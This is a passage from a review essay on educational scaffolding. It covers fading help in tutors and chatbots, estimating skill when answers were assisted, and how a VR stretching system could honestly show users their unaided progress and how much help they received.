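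*Permanent Scaffolding of Social Expertise* describes how the tutor had to let the child set the pace as far as possible and offer instruction only at particular stages. Educators came to expect that a tutor's help would be withdrawn once the child could manage without it, as builders take scaffolding down once a wall can stand. Hendrick notes in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that half of the tutor's six functions concerned motivation, such as gaining the child's interest and managing frustration. Later versions of scaffolding have tended to neglect these functions and concentrate on simplifying and explaining the task.

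### A rule for tutors

In 1978, Wood and two colleagues tested a rule that tutors should give more help after a child fails and less after a child succeeds, so that help decreases automatically as the child improves. They compared it with demonstrating, giving only spoken instruction, and switching between the two. Children whose tutor followed the rule did far better when they later worked alone. The reported advantages ranged from 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for a teaching method, and each group had only eight children.

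In *What it takes to tutor* (2025), Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds and found no advantage for the rule. Bad tutoring probably does not explain this, because the tutors followed their instructions 68.9% of the time, compared with 70% in the original experiment. According to Hendrick, the other three groups did about as well as their counterparts in 1978. The original eight children who did so well had made far more attempts at the puzzle, so they may have been unusually keen.

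The replication compared different kinds of help with one another, so it does not show that help was useless. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit said that scaffolding works less well than people believed and depends on timing and fine-tuning. Three-year-olds also lose attention easily, and older learners might respond differently. But the result gives anyone who builds the rule into software a reason for caution. One success or failure is weak evidence of what a person can do, so a system that reacts to each one will often react to chance.

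### What triggers the reduction

A system can reduce help after a set amount of practice, when measured performance reaches some level, or when the user chooses. *Instructional Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, 2017) gives examples of all three. One program gave high-school students sentence openings to complete, then only a simple prompt, and then nothing, on a fixed schedule. Another had four levels of help: none, a hint, an example and the answer. Students started with hints, then moved to no help if they answered correctly or to an example if they did not. In other programs, students press a button when they think they no longer need support.

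A timetable requires no measurement, but it removes help too early for slow learners and too late for fast ones. A rule based on performance avoids this if the system measures skill well. The robot in Emken's walking experiment used a continuous version of this rule. It gradually reduced its force while the person walked normally and restored it after unusual steps.

Letting users choose how much help they get assumes that they can tell how much they need. Some students press the hint button in tutoring software repeatedly until it shows the answer, and the chess players with a best-move button used it more each week. But letting users choose does not always do harm. *Who regulates?*, an experiment with about 100 people, found no significant difference in learning or self-efficacy between learners who regulated their own work and those whose work was regulated by the system.

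Designers must also decide what to reduce. LearnLab, a learning science research centre, lists several possibilities. A language program can first show a Chinese character with its meaning, then show the character alone and ask for the meaning. A tutor can delay its feedback, leave longer gaps between similar problems, or move from concrete examples to abstract statements. The statistics student's chatbot could check every line of her work at first and only her final answer later.

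Some help should not fade. The learning scientist Roy Pea argued in 2004 that computer support that never fades is better described as distributed cognition, in which a person and a tool share the thinking a task requires. That description suits a smartphone assistant for blind users, but not a tutor for an exam that students must take alone.

### Schedules compared

*The extent and arrangement of assistance during training impacts test performance* (Tullis, Goldstone and Hanson, 2015) compares schedules of help most directly. Participants learned an unfamiliar way of moving a computer mouse, with help on one of five schedules: constantly, never, at random, on alternating attempts, or often at first and less later. Everyone then took a test without help.

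People with constant help did better during training than people with none, but they did worst of the five groups in the test. People whose help faded did best, even compared with those who had practised without help throughout, so the early help must have taught them something. Tullis and colleagues suggest that fading lets people build an internal model of what the help does without coming to depend on the help.

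Fading also makes the last part of practice closely resemble the test, which could explain its advantage even if the gradual reduction itself has no effect. *Progressive reduction versus fixed level of support during training* (Snapp-Childs, Wang and Bingham, 2016) provides some evidence on this. Adults used a stylus to push a bead along a twisting wire path while a simulated magnetic force held the stylus to the wire. The force faded for one group and stayed at a medium or low level for the others.

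After training, people who had practised with a constant low force did as well as those whose help had faded, and the medium-force group did worse. But the low-force group performed significantly worse during training. In this task, people learned no more from fading help than from a little constant help, but fading made practice easier, which can matter a great deal to a patient who might otherwise give up.

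Feedback can also be reduced gradually as people improve. In 1990, Carolee Winstein and Richard Schmidt had people practise a precisely timed arm movement with a lever. One group saw their errors after every attempt. The other group saw them after half of their attempts on average, mostly early in practice. Both groups did about equally well during practice, but the group with less feedback did better in a later test without feedback.

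Schmidt and Bjork (1992) used such findings to argue against judging a training method by how well people perform during training. The second group received less feedback overall, as well as a declining schedule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fading.

*From Scaffolding to Internalization* (2026), an experiment on cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) training, shows how much the timing of the test matters. It compared two versions of a training system that displayed visual guidance and physically guided trainees' chest compressions. One version kept this support throughout, while the other reduced it as trainees progressed.

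Immediately after training, the group with constant support was more accurate, scoring 0.82 for depth and 0.85 for rate, compared with 0.79 and 0.83 for the group whose support had been gradually reduced. Thirty days later, the group with reduced support was more accurate. A hospital that tested its staff only on the day of the course would therefore have chosen the training they retained less well. The comparison involved only about two dozen people, so the size of the later advantage is uncertain.

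### Removing one step at a time

A worked example shows every step of a solution. In 2002, Alexander Renkl, Robert Atkinson and colleagues tested a way to turn examples gradually into problems. Learners first studied a complete example, then filled in one missing step in the next example and two in the one after that, until they were solving the whole problem. The comparison group alternated between complete examples and complete problems.

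In one classroom experiment and two laboratory experiments, learners whose worked examples gradually left out more solution steps did better on similar new problems. The evidence of a benefit on very different problems was weaker. These learners also made fewer errors during practice, which seemed to explain part of the benefit.

Removing help with the last step first worked better than starting with the first step. A statistics student would begin by comparing a finished test statistic with the critical value, then learn to calculate the statistic as well, and only later choose the test. At each stage she sees how someone else reached the point where she takes over. If she loses help with the first step first, she has to choose a method before she has completed any part of one.

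Ron Salden and colleagues later adapted this to individual students. They added worked examples to geometry-learning software that asked students to name the rule behind each step. One version removed worked steps on a fixed schedule, and another removed a step once a student's explanations showed they understood it. A laboratory experiment and a classroom experiment both gave some evidence that students learned most from the adaptive version. Pavlik and Koedinger cite it in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula* as a case where fitting help to the student had worked.

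The software supplied the step but left the explanation to the user, so it could measure the user's understanding while still helping. A chatbot that supplies both has no work from the user with which to measure understanding.

### Estimating skill from helped answers

Tutoring software often uses Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s, to decide when a student has mastered a skill. The method assumes that the student either knows the skill or does not, and it keeps a running estimate, *m*, of the probability that she does. A student who knows the skill can still slip, with probability *s*, and one who does not can still get the answer right, with probability *g*, called the guess rate. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

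*m*′ = *m* × (1 − *s*) / [*m* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *m*) × *g*]

The student may also have learned the skill from the attempt itself, with probability *t*, so the estimate for the next problem is

next *m* = *m*′ + (1 − *m*′) × *t*

Suppose the software starts at *m* = 0.30, with a slip rate of 0.10, a learning rate of 0.15 and a guess rate of 0.20. The student answers one problem correctly by herself. The first equation gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66, and the second raises it to 0.71.

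Now suppose she has a chatbot that makes a correct answer likely even if she does not know the skill, so the guess rate is 0.80. The same answer then raises the estimate only to 0.43. The last column below shows what the estimate would be if the software ignored her answers and counted only the learning it assumes she gets from each attempt.

| Correct answers in a row | Without help (*g* = 0.20) | With help (*g* = 0.80) | Answers ignored |
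|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Three unaided successes make mastery almost certain, but three helped ones raise its estimated probability only from 0.30 to 0.63. Most of that rise comes from the assumption that practice teaches, which would bring the estimate to 0.57 even without any information about her answers. If she copied the answers and learned nothing (*t* = 0), three helped successes would raise the estimate only to 0.38.

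One problem attempted without help gives the software much more information about a student's skill. If the estimate is 0.63, it rises to 0.90 when she solves a problem alone and falls back to 0.30 when she fails. Before a system reduces help to match a user's skill, it must therefore test the user without help, or at least test a part of the task that the help does not supply. These tests can be brief, and they also give the student some of the practice she needs.

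Tutoring software usually counts a step as correct only if the student gets it right on the first attempt without asking the software for a hint. But it cannot detect help from a chatbot in another window. If it treats those three helped answers as unaided, it will estimate the student's mastery at 0.99 and withdraw its support, when the true value is nearer 0.63.

Success with help can be an even worse guide to skill than the model implies. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played a board game with an AI assistant and then without it. Players who did better with the assistant tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). Perhaps the players who relied on it most had the most to gain from it and learned the least. A rule that reduced help as assisted scores rose would have tended to remove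 it first from the players who did worse alone.

### When the prompts stop

Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of AI assistance on student agency*, tested what students do when help stops during an ordinary course. Over eight weeks, 1,625 students in ten courses reviewed learning materials that other students had written. Software checked each review and, if it was too vague or too similar to the student's earlier comments, prompted the student to improve it. Everyone received these prompts for four weeks. The researchers then randomly divided the students into four groups for the next four weeks:

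- One group kept the AI prompts.
- One group received no prompts.
- One group had a checklist for monitoring their own work in place of the prompts.
- One group had both the prompts and the checklist.

*Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that students who lost the prompts wrote worse reviews than students who kept them. Their reviews were shorter, less relevant and more like their own earlier ones, and the software flagged more of them as inadequate. The students who lost the prompts did not spend significantly less time on their reviews, so they had not simply stopped trying.

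The results for the checklist are less clear. Darvishi and colleagues conclude that it partly made up for the missing prompts, while Hedrih describes the checklist group's reviews as similarly poor. Both say it was less effective than the prompts, and adding it to the prompts brought no significant improvement.

Darvishi and colleagues conclude that students tended to rely on the AI rather than learn from it. The comparison shows that the prompts still improved reviews after four weeks, but students could have learned a good deal and still benefited from a reminder. To measure that learning, the researchers would have needed reviews from before the prompts began, or a group that never had them. They also stopped the prompts all at once, so the experiment cannot show whether gradual withdrawal would have worked better.

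The prompts already followed a kind of performance rule, because students who wrote a good review did not see any prompts. In principle, the prompts should have faded as students improved. But students could submit a quick draft and wait for the software to find its faults, which would teach them little about finding faults themselves. If that happened, the rule reduced the help but gave students no reason to work without it.

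### Whether fading adds anything

The largest body of evidence gives little support to the belief that computer help must fade. Belland and three colleagues combined 144 experiments in science, technology, engineering and mathematics education in *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017). Students who had computer-based scaffolding did better than control groups by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. The benefit did not differ significantly according to whether the help changed over time:

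| How the help changed | Outcomes measured | Average benefit (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decreased only | 12 | 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.87 |
| Increased only | 62 | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| Increased and decreased | 43 | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Did not change | 216 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |

What triggered changes in help made no significant difference either. The average benefit was 0.47 when the changes depended on students' performance, 0.45 when students chose them, and 0.62 when they followed a fixed schedule.

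Belland concludes from this that designers should look to other features of scaffolding. But only 12 of the 333 outcomes came from help that purely faded, and their confidence interval runs from slightly worse than constant help to nearly twice as good. The analysis also compares different programs in different courses, whereas Tullis and colleagues varied only the schedule. Help with an open-ended scientific problem may leave students much more to do than help with a mouse movement, so it might do less harm if it never faded.

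The team's earlier analyses give another reason for caution. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2014) covered 35 studies and found that help worked better when it adapted to performance than when it faded on a fixed schedule. *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* found that help also worked better when it did not fade than when it faded on a fixed schedule. Yet in the 2017 analysis, fixed schedules had the highest average. Because adding studies changes the order this much, none of the rankings is a good basis for choosing a design.

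A direct test of adaptive help also found no advantage. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* assigned 31 people to adaptive support and 31 to support that did not adapt in a medical training game. The groups did not differ significantly on a test of the same skills outside the game, or on a later one. Groups this small could miss a modest benefit, but the experiment provides no evidence that adaptive support was worth the extra work for the game's designers.

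Help can also fade too early. In the bead-and-wire experiment, people performed worse while they practised with little support. This matters when mistakes are dangerous or a real patient depends on the result. Repeated failure may also quickly lower a beginner's confidence, since players in the maze experiment learned more about their own skill from losses than from wins.

A good estimate of mastery reduces these risks but does not remove them. If a tutor stops helping at an estimate of 0.93, about 7% of students at that level will not yet know the skill. In a course that covers 20 such skills, a typical student would lose help on one or two she had not learned. This does little harm if the tutor restores help after her next failure, but she will be left stuck if help is withdrawn on a fixed schedule regardless of her later performance.

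### Chatbots that hold back

General-purpose chatbots do not usually reduce their help unless someone designs them to. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined students' conversations with a general-purpose assistant during a course and found that it overwhelmingly gave substantial help, whatever the assignment. But students who received less direct help did not reliably do better in the three exams they took without AI. Once the researchers controlled for earlier grades and students' behavior in the conversations, the amount of scaffolding explained only another 1 or 2 percentage points of the variation in scores, an effect that could be due to chance.

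This does not settle whether direct answers do harm, because nobody assigned students to receive them. Struggling students may ask for answers, but so may strong students who want to save time on work they could do themselves. There was also little variation to study if nearly all the replies gave a lot of help.

Experiments that assign people to more restrained chatbots show more benefit, though not always. Students who used GPT Tutor avoided the drop in exam scores that came with a plain chatbot, but they did no better than students who used a textbook. Eleftheriou and colleagues found that guided hints improved learning without significantly increasing how demanding people found the work. Less help does not have to make a task unpleasant, at least when a chatbot breaks it into manageable steps.

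Other designs change what the learner does before help arrives. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a tool that guides learners to ask a chatbot specific questions. The researchers expected specific questions to produce narrower answers, leaving learners more to work out. Learners benefited, but narrower answers did not seem to be the reason. One participant complained that the chatbot sometimes included the full answer when asked for a hint. The researchers suggest that learners may have gained from working out what to ask, or from thinking harder about the replies.

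The board-game experiment offers similar evidence. In later games without the assistant, players who had explained their reasoning to it in at least 40% of their messages finished with an average of 1.78 more discs (about 0.6 standard deviations) than people who had never had help. They chose to explain themselves, so they may have been more thoughtful players from the start. Overall, players who had used the assistant had no reliable advantage once it was gone, but they rated their success in the unaided round more highly than the comparison group did.

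A chatbot can also wait to help until the user has made an attempt. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students wrote hints for someone whose program contained a mistake. Some saw an AI-written hint from the start, while others saw it only after writing their own, which they could then revise. The students who had to wait spent more time on the exercise, so any extra learning could come from the additional practice rather than the delay. The comparison of learning included only 15 students in that group and 20 in each of the other two groups, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

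All of these designs limit help, but most keep the limit constant, so they do not test fading. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) proposes an AI tutor closer to the original idea, which gives more or less help depending on what the learner does. To find out whether this is worthwhile, researchers could give one class a chatbot that always offers hints and another class the same chatbot with hints that become rarer as students pass short unaided tests, then examine both classes weeks later. They would also need to know whether students had used other chatbots in the meantime, since students could get answers from those even as the hints became rarer.

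## Progress feedback and telling users how much they were helped

To reduce help at the right pace, a system has to test how well users perform unaided, and it can show them the results. This progress feedback lets people see how their own ability has changed instead of guessing from successes they had help with. A system can also tell users how much it helped. But feedback sometimes makes people perform worse, and people who learn they had help may stop taking credit for the part they did themselves.

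The virtual-reality stretching prototype by Butaslac and colleagues is a useful case because the help it gives is a distance, which the headset can measure. Nobody can measure how much help most chatbots give.

### The stretching prototype

The user sits and bends forward to reach for a virtual target. When support is on, the headset shows the virtual hand ahead of the real one, a technique called hand redirection. For example, if the target is 30 cm from the starting point and the virtual hand is 4 cm ahead (both figures are invented), the user touches the target after moving the real hand only 26 cm.

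Butaslac and colleagues think people often give up stretching because it feels unmanageable, even when they are physically able to do it. They intend each early touch to be a small mastery experience, which Bandura ranked first among the sources of self-efficacy.

As safeguards, the paper also proposes keeping the shift small enough that people rarely notice it while they move. Outside the exercise, the system could display progress after each session, report the true trend in performance, or fade the support. Users would then feel successful during the exercise but still learn what they can really do.

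The researchers plan to compare support on with support off over repeated short sessions, but they have no results yet. They will ask participants how manageable the stretch felt, how confident they are, and whether they or the system produced the success. They also plan to look for signs of dependence, such as refusing to practise without the shift.

Butaslac and colleagues want users to succeed sooner while making much the same movement, but a user who touches the target at 26 cm has no reason to stretch to 30. To keep the physical exercise the same, designers would have to move the target further away. The user would then see a longer reach but would not find the stretch any easier.

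### Whether flattering results build confidence

An experiment on kicking gives the idea some support. In *Exaggeration of Avatar Flexibility in Virtual Reality* (Granqvist, Takala and colleagues, 2018), 30 people performed martial-arts kicks while their avatar's hips rotated further than their own. Butaslac and colleagues report that moderate exaggeration made people feel more competent and the movement feel more natural.

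But people who feel competent in a virtual body may not feel more capable in their own. *Trick the Body Trick the Mind* (2020) cites an experiment by Day and colleagues in which people adjusted to an avatar with long arms, provided they got feedback on their actions. Someone who stretches while the headset shows their hand shifted from its real position might learn how far the avatar can reach, but lose the confidence this gives them when they take the headset off.

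A second experiment supports the proposal less than Butaslac and colleagues suggest. In *Enhancing Self-Efficacy in VR Kendama Juggling Task*, Inamura, Takahashi and Nagata (2025) studied people playing virtual kendama, a Japanese toy in which the player catches a ball on a wooden handle. Self-efficacy improved when people first watched someone slightly better than themselves, and when they received rewards. Making the task easier did not contribute significantly to the improvement.

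Butaslac's paper cites this experiment as evidence that a system can raise self-efficacy by shaping people's experience of success, even if their performance improves less. But lowering the difficulty, the change by Inamura and colleagues that most resembles a shifted hand, had no reliable effect. The kendama result therefore weakens the case for the shifted hand. It doesn't refute it, because users who don't notice the shift can't discount their success the way players can when they notice that a task has become easier.

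The shift may also have physical drawbacks. Butaslac and colleagues cite a study by Xiong and colleagues in which a similar mismatch increased motivation and effort and mostly went unnoticed. But they also cite Feick and colleagues, who found that long exposure to unnoticeable redirection can make people less accurate at sensing where their hand is, with limited immediate recovery. In *Investigation on the impact of White Lie on performance in VR pitching*, Murakami and Inamura (2024) raise the concern that performance may drop once the flattering display stops. Huang's wrist game, which also changed only the picture, produced no detectable learning.

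### Hidden or disclosed help

If users aren't told about the 4 cm shift, they can take full credit for touching the target but will overestimate their reach. Telling them gives them an accurate picture, but they may then dismiss the whole reach as the system's work, even though their own body covered 26 of the 30 cm. Game designers face the same dilemma when they help weaker players compete with stronger ones, and several experiments have tested how players react.

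*Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play* (Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues, 2011) compared three aiming aids in a shooting-gallery game. Two significantly narrowed the gap in scores: a cursor that covers a wider area, and targets that attract the cursor. Less skilled players had more fun when an aid made them competitive. After learning about the help, they still thought it was good for playing in a group.

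Gerling, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of balancing for physical abilities on player performance, experience and self-esteem*, tested three ways of evening out a dance game between two players. The openly visible method, which commercial games commonly use, lowered players' self-esteem and made them feel less connected to each other. Hidden help raised self-esteem and narrowed the score gap without changing who won. The methods also gave different kinds of help, so visibility may not explain the whole difference.

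*How Disclosing Skill Assistance Affects Play Experience* (Depping, Mandryk and colleagues, 2016) examined the effects of telling players about skill assistance in a multiplayer shooting game. *The Trick is to Stay Behind?* (Gonçalves, Barros and colleagues, 2024) cites it among studies suggesting that telling players need not spoil a game and can make it seem fairer. It also cites studies in which knowing about the help reduced weaker players' self-esteem, motivation or sense of achievement.

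Sako, Ikeda and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?*, varied aiming help and the disclosure of that help separately. Four players with upper-limb disabilities and five without competed one-on-one in a shooting game. The average gap in scores was 556 points without help and between 282 and 344 with it, and players rated the matches with help as fairer and more enjoyable. Disclosure made no notable difference to the scores or ratings, though nine players are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

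In interviews, seven of the nine players thought games should disclose assistance. The players with disabilities saw no need to hide their help. Novices without disabilities wanted to know when an opponent had help because knowing would make losing easier to accept, which suggests that disclosure also affects how opponents explain a defeat. Skilled players did not mind either way, since they expected to win.

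These experiments provide more evidence about enjoyment and fairness than about what players credit for their results. A weaker player may approve of the help and still credit it with every hit. *Why is This Happening to Me?* (Depping and Mandryk, 2017) introduced a questionnaire on players' attributions, noting that games research had no validated way to measure what players thought had caused their results.

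The most direct evidence that hidden help inflates people's view of their own skill is weak and comes from a student dissertation. *Assistance in Games* (Lusty, 2026) compared versions of a platform game with no help, visible help and invisible help, and reports that invisible help consistently improved players' experience and their perception of their skill. This effect would be welcome in a game, where overrating one's aim does little harm, but it would be a problem in training, because someone who overrates their reach may lean too far for a cup on a high shelf.

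A user who stretches alone also has no opponent who might feel cheated and nobody to look weak in front of, which removes some of the reasons for and against disclosure. Disclosure may therefore harm self-esteem less than in the dance game, but the games experiments cannot show how much less.

Disclosing help might affect users less if they activate the help themselves. For *Balancing Group Exergames in Virtual Reality*, Mantz, König and colleagues (2026) asked focus groups how an exercise game should adjust its difficulty. Participants worried that weaker players would be discouraged if they discovered that the game had become easier for them. They wanted to know about the adjustment from the start and to activate any advantage themselves. In a later test with 14 pairs, players found an adaptive version fairer than the ordinary one, but felt no more or less competent. Letting users activate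 help also has a risk, since the chess players who could press a button to reveal the best move did so more every week.

### Why success alone is not enough

The shifted hand is meant to build confidence through repeated success. In 1975, the psychologist Carol Dweck tested whether repeated success prepares children for failure. She worked with 12 children aged 8 to 13 whose performance collapsed when they failed. Over many sessions of arithmetic, half of them received only problems they could complete. The other half also succeeded most of the time, but they failed a few problems in each session, and the experimenter told them they should have tried harder.

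After later failing at a mathematics task, the children who had only succeeded still did much worse. Those who had learned to attribute failure to a lack of effort did as well as before or better. They also now put more weight on effort, and less on ability, when they explained their failures.

The experiment was very small, and the second group had both practised failing and heard a new explanation for failure, so either could have helped them. But it shows that a long series of successes may leave people no better prepared for their first failure. A user whose virtual hand always touches the target is in a similar position to the first group, and will first fail when the support ends.

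Dweck's remedy would not suit everyone who stretches. Children can usually try harder at arithmetic, but an older person may reach less far because of a stiff hip or a bad night's sleep. Telling that person to push harder could be wrong and injure them. It would be safer to point to something they can change, such as how long they hold each stretch, and to suggest professional advice if their reach keeps getting shorter.

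### When progress feedback helps and when it harms

In an experiment published in 1983, Dale Schunk tested progress feedback with children who struggled with subtraction. The children worked through practice pages over several sessions. Some recorded how many pages they had completed, an adult recorded it for others, and the rest had no record. Both groups with a record ended up with higher self-efficacy, better subtraction skills and more persistence than the group without one. Who kept the record made no significant difference, so the information probably mattered more than the act of writing it down.

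The record counted pages rather than correct answers, but it was still a reasonable sign of progress because the children had done the pages themselves. A count of targets touched with a shifted hand would be far less informative, since the system can produce a touch even if the user has not improved.

Schunk also found that the wording of feedback matters. In a 1982 experiment, children told that they had been working hard learned subtraction faster and became more confident than children told that they needed to work hard. In 1993, Schunk and Carl Swartz taught children a strategy for writing paragraphs. The children who did best had the goal of learning the strategy and periodically heard how they were progressing with it.

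In 1996, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 comparisons from 131 papers on feedback. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but it made performance worse in more than a third of the comparisons. Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback becomes less effective as it shifts people's attention from the task to themselves.

| Type of feedback | Average effect with this feature | Average effect without it |
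|---|---|---|
| Shows change since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Contains praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Strongly threatens self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |

The first row of the table supports using progress displays, and the other two suggest that these displays should avoid compliments and comparisons that make people feel inferior. However, the experiments differed in many other ways, so the features in the table may not have caused the differences in the figures.

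A progress display can also fail to improve performance. *A Learning Support System of Acquiring Four Skills* describes software that measured four component skills of a real kendama trick, then showed players a graph and a written evaluation of each. The software did not significantly raise their success rate, but it kept them motivated to work on at least one of the skills, bending and stretching the knees. Players may have needed more practice to combine the skills, or the graphs may not have shown them how to improve.

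### A display for the stretching exercise

These findings suggest a display with three parts: the user's unaided reach over time, the amount of help, and the specific things the user did. It would appear after each session so it does not interrupt movement. Users would learn before the first session that the virtual hand will sometimes run ahead of the real one, and could turn this off.

The system needs a separate test with support off to measure unaided reach. Subtracting the shift from the virtual reach does not work if the user stops on touching the target, because the result is then always 26 cm, even for someone who could have reached 28. If the test has no target, the user has nothing to miss and stretches as far as is comfortable. The test should come at the same point in every session, before the assisted stretches, because people reach further once their muscles are warm and the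 shifted hand may disturb their sense of position.

People's impressions of how they did can't replace this test. In the board-game experiment in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, perceived success correlated with actual score at 0.41, so it accounted for only about 17% of the variation in scores.

The display should also avoid treating random variation as progress. Suppose a person's reach varies from one attempt to the next with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm, and the system averages three attempts per session. The difference between two sessions then has a standard deviation of

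1.5 × √(2/3) ≈ 1.2 cm

Chance alone often produces a change of 1 cm, but rarely one of more than about 2.4 cm (two standard deviations). The display should show "about the same" for any change smaller than that.

The display should show the amount of help in centimetres, separately from the user's own reach. A combined figure such as "87% you, 13% system" would match the distances (26 cm and 4 cm out of 30 cm) but misrepresent the effort, because the last few centimetres of a stretch are much harder than the first. If the display showed only that support was on, the user could not tell whether the system had supplied 1 cm or 10 cm.

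The display could credit the user for specific actions, such as the number of stretches they held for the full time. Only the user can have done this, so the shift gives them no reason to discount it. This feedback also keeps attention on the task, as Kluger and DeNisi recommend. Gonçalves and colleagues similarly found, in a game they tested with eight pairs of players, that players wanted a victory to reflect their individual achievements.

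People who credit themselves with more of a text may not feel more confident as writers. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) compared an AI that guided people as they wrote about gratitude with one that wrote with them. On a slider from "Me" to "AI", the guided group credited themselves with more of the text than the co-writing group did. But the two groups did not differ in writing self-efficacy, and the co-writing group found their system easier to use.

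### Four sessions with the same assisted score

In an invented example, Rosa and Tom each stretch towards a target 30 cm away. At the start of every session, the headset measures how far each can reach unaided, then shifts the virtual hand by the distance they fall short.

| Session | Assisted reach (both) | Rosa's unaided reach | Help for Rosa | Tom's unaided reach | Help for Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
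| 1 | 30 cm | 24 cm | 6 cm | 27 cm | 3 cm |
| 2 | 30 cm | 25 cm | 5 cm | 27 cm | 3 cm |
| 3 | 30 cm | 26 cm | 4 cm | 25 cm | 5 cm |
| 4 | 30 cm | 28 cm | 2 cm | 24 cm | 6 cm |

Rosa and Tom have identical records of assisted reach. If they see only those records, Rosa may conclude that a month of stretching has achieved nothing, and give up just as it is working. Tom may believe his reach is steady when it is declining, because the system keeps compensating for the decline. Telling them only that support was on would not correct either mistake.

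After the fourth session, Rosa's display could read:

- Your reach without help: 28 cm, up from 24 cm in session 1.
- Help during the exercise: your hand appeared 2 cm ahead, down from 6 cm.
- You held 8 of 10 stretches for the full 20 seconds.

Her 4 cm gain is well above the 2.4 cm that chance could plausibly explain, although her 1 cm gain between the first two sessions was below that. If she touches the target with less help each time, she can see that her own reach has replaced part of the help. Otherwise, she might think that her success still depended entirely on the headset.

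Tom's display is harder to write. His reach has fallen by 3 cm, which is probably more than chance, and his help has doubled. If he held only 4 of 10 stretches for the full time, the display could suggest holding the next ones longer, which would give him something to do without naming a cause. He may have stretched less because the help made it unnecessary, but he may also have been ill, or stiff from gardening. A few sessions without the shift could help identify the cause, as long as he does not find them too discouraging.

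An honest display could still lead Tom to quit, since he would have enjoyed four successful sessions if nobody had told him about the decline. But without that information, he would have continued an exercise that wasn't helping him, and the system would have had to increase the shift until he noticed it. Because he might quit, designers should word bad news carefully and offer a next step, but they should still show him his unaided reach.

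### Tested and untested parts

Nobody has tested this display as a whole. The evidence for its parts comes from different tasks and different people:

| Part of the display | Closest evidence | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Progress over time | Schunk's children gained confidence and skill from a record of their practice | Adults who also receive help will benefit from a record of their unaided reach |
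| Amount of help | Sako and colleagues found little effect of disclosing aiming help, and visible help lowered self-esteem in Gerling and colleagues' dance game | Exact amounts, shown over several weeks, will lead users to discount the right share of their success |
| Credit for specific actions | Schunk's children did better when they heard that they had been working hard | Users will keep this credit after they learn about the shift |
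| Help explained outside the exercise | Bateman and colleagues' players still approved of the help after learning about it | A shifted hand will still build confidence when users know about it beforehand |

The last inference matters most for the prototype because, if the confidence gain disappears when users know about the shift, designers would have to choose between deceiving them and giving up the benefit. Butaslac and colleagues leave open whether disclosing the shift can preserve trust without eliminating the confidence gain.

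Educators have made similar recommendations without testing them. Feng and Sudiarta (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Supported Learning Collaboration*, advise teachers to mix AI-supported work with AI-free tasks and to keep students' own contributions visible. Their evidence is a survey of 212 Chinese university students. Students who used AI more in their learning tended to have lower self-efficacy, and those with lower self-efficacy tended to be more anxious about reading and writing unaided. The survey can't show that AI caused the anxiety, or that visible contributions would relieve it.

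The planned comparison of support on and support off will not test the display either, because the help differs between the two conditions. A suitable experiment would give everyone the same shift and randomly vary what they see after each session: only their assisted reach, a notice that they had help, or the full display. After several weeks, participants would predict how far they could reach without the headset, then try it. The researchers would also need to check who was still stretching a month later.
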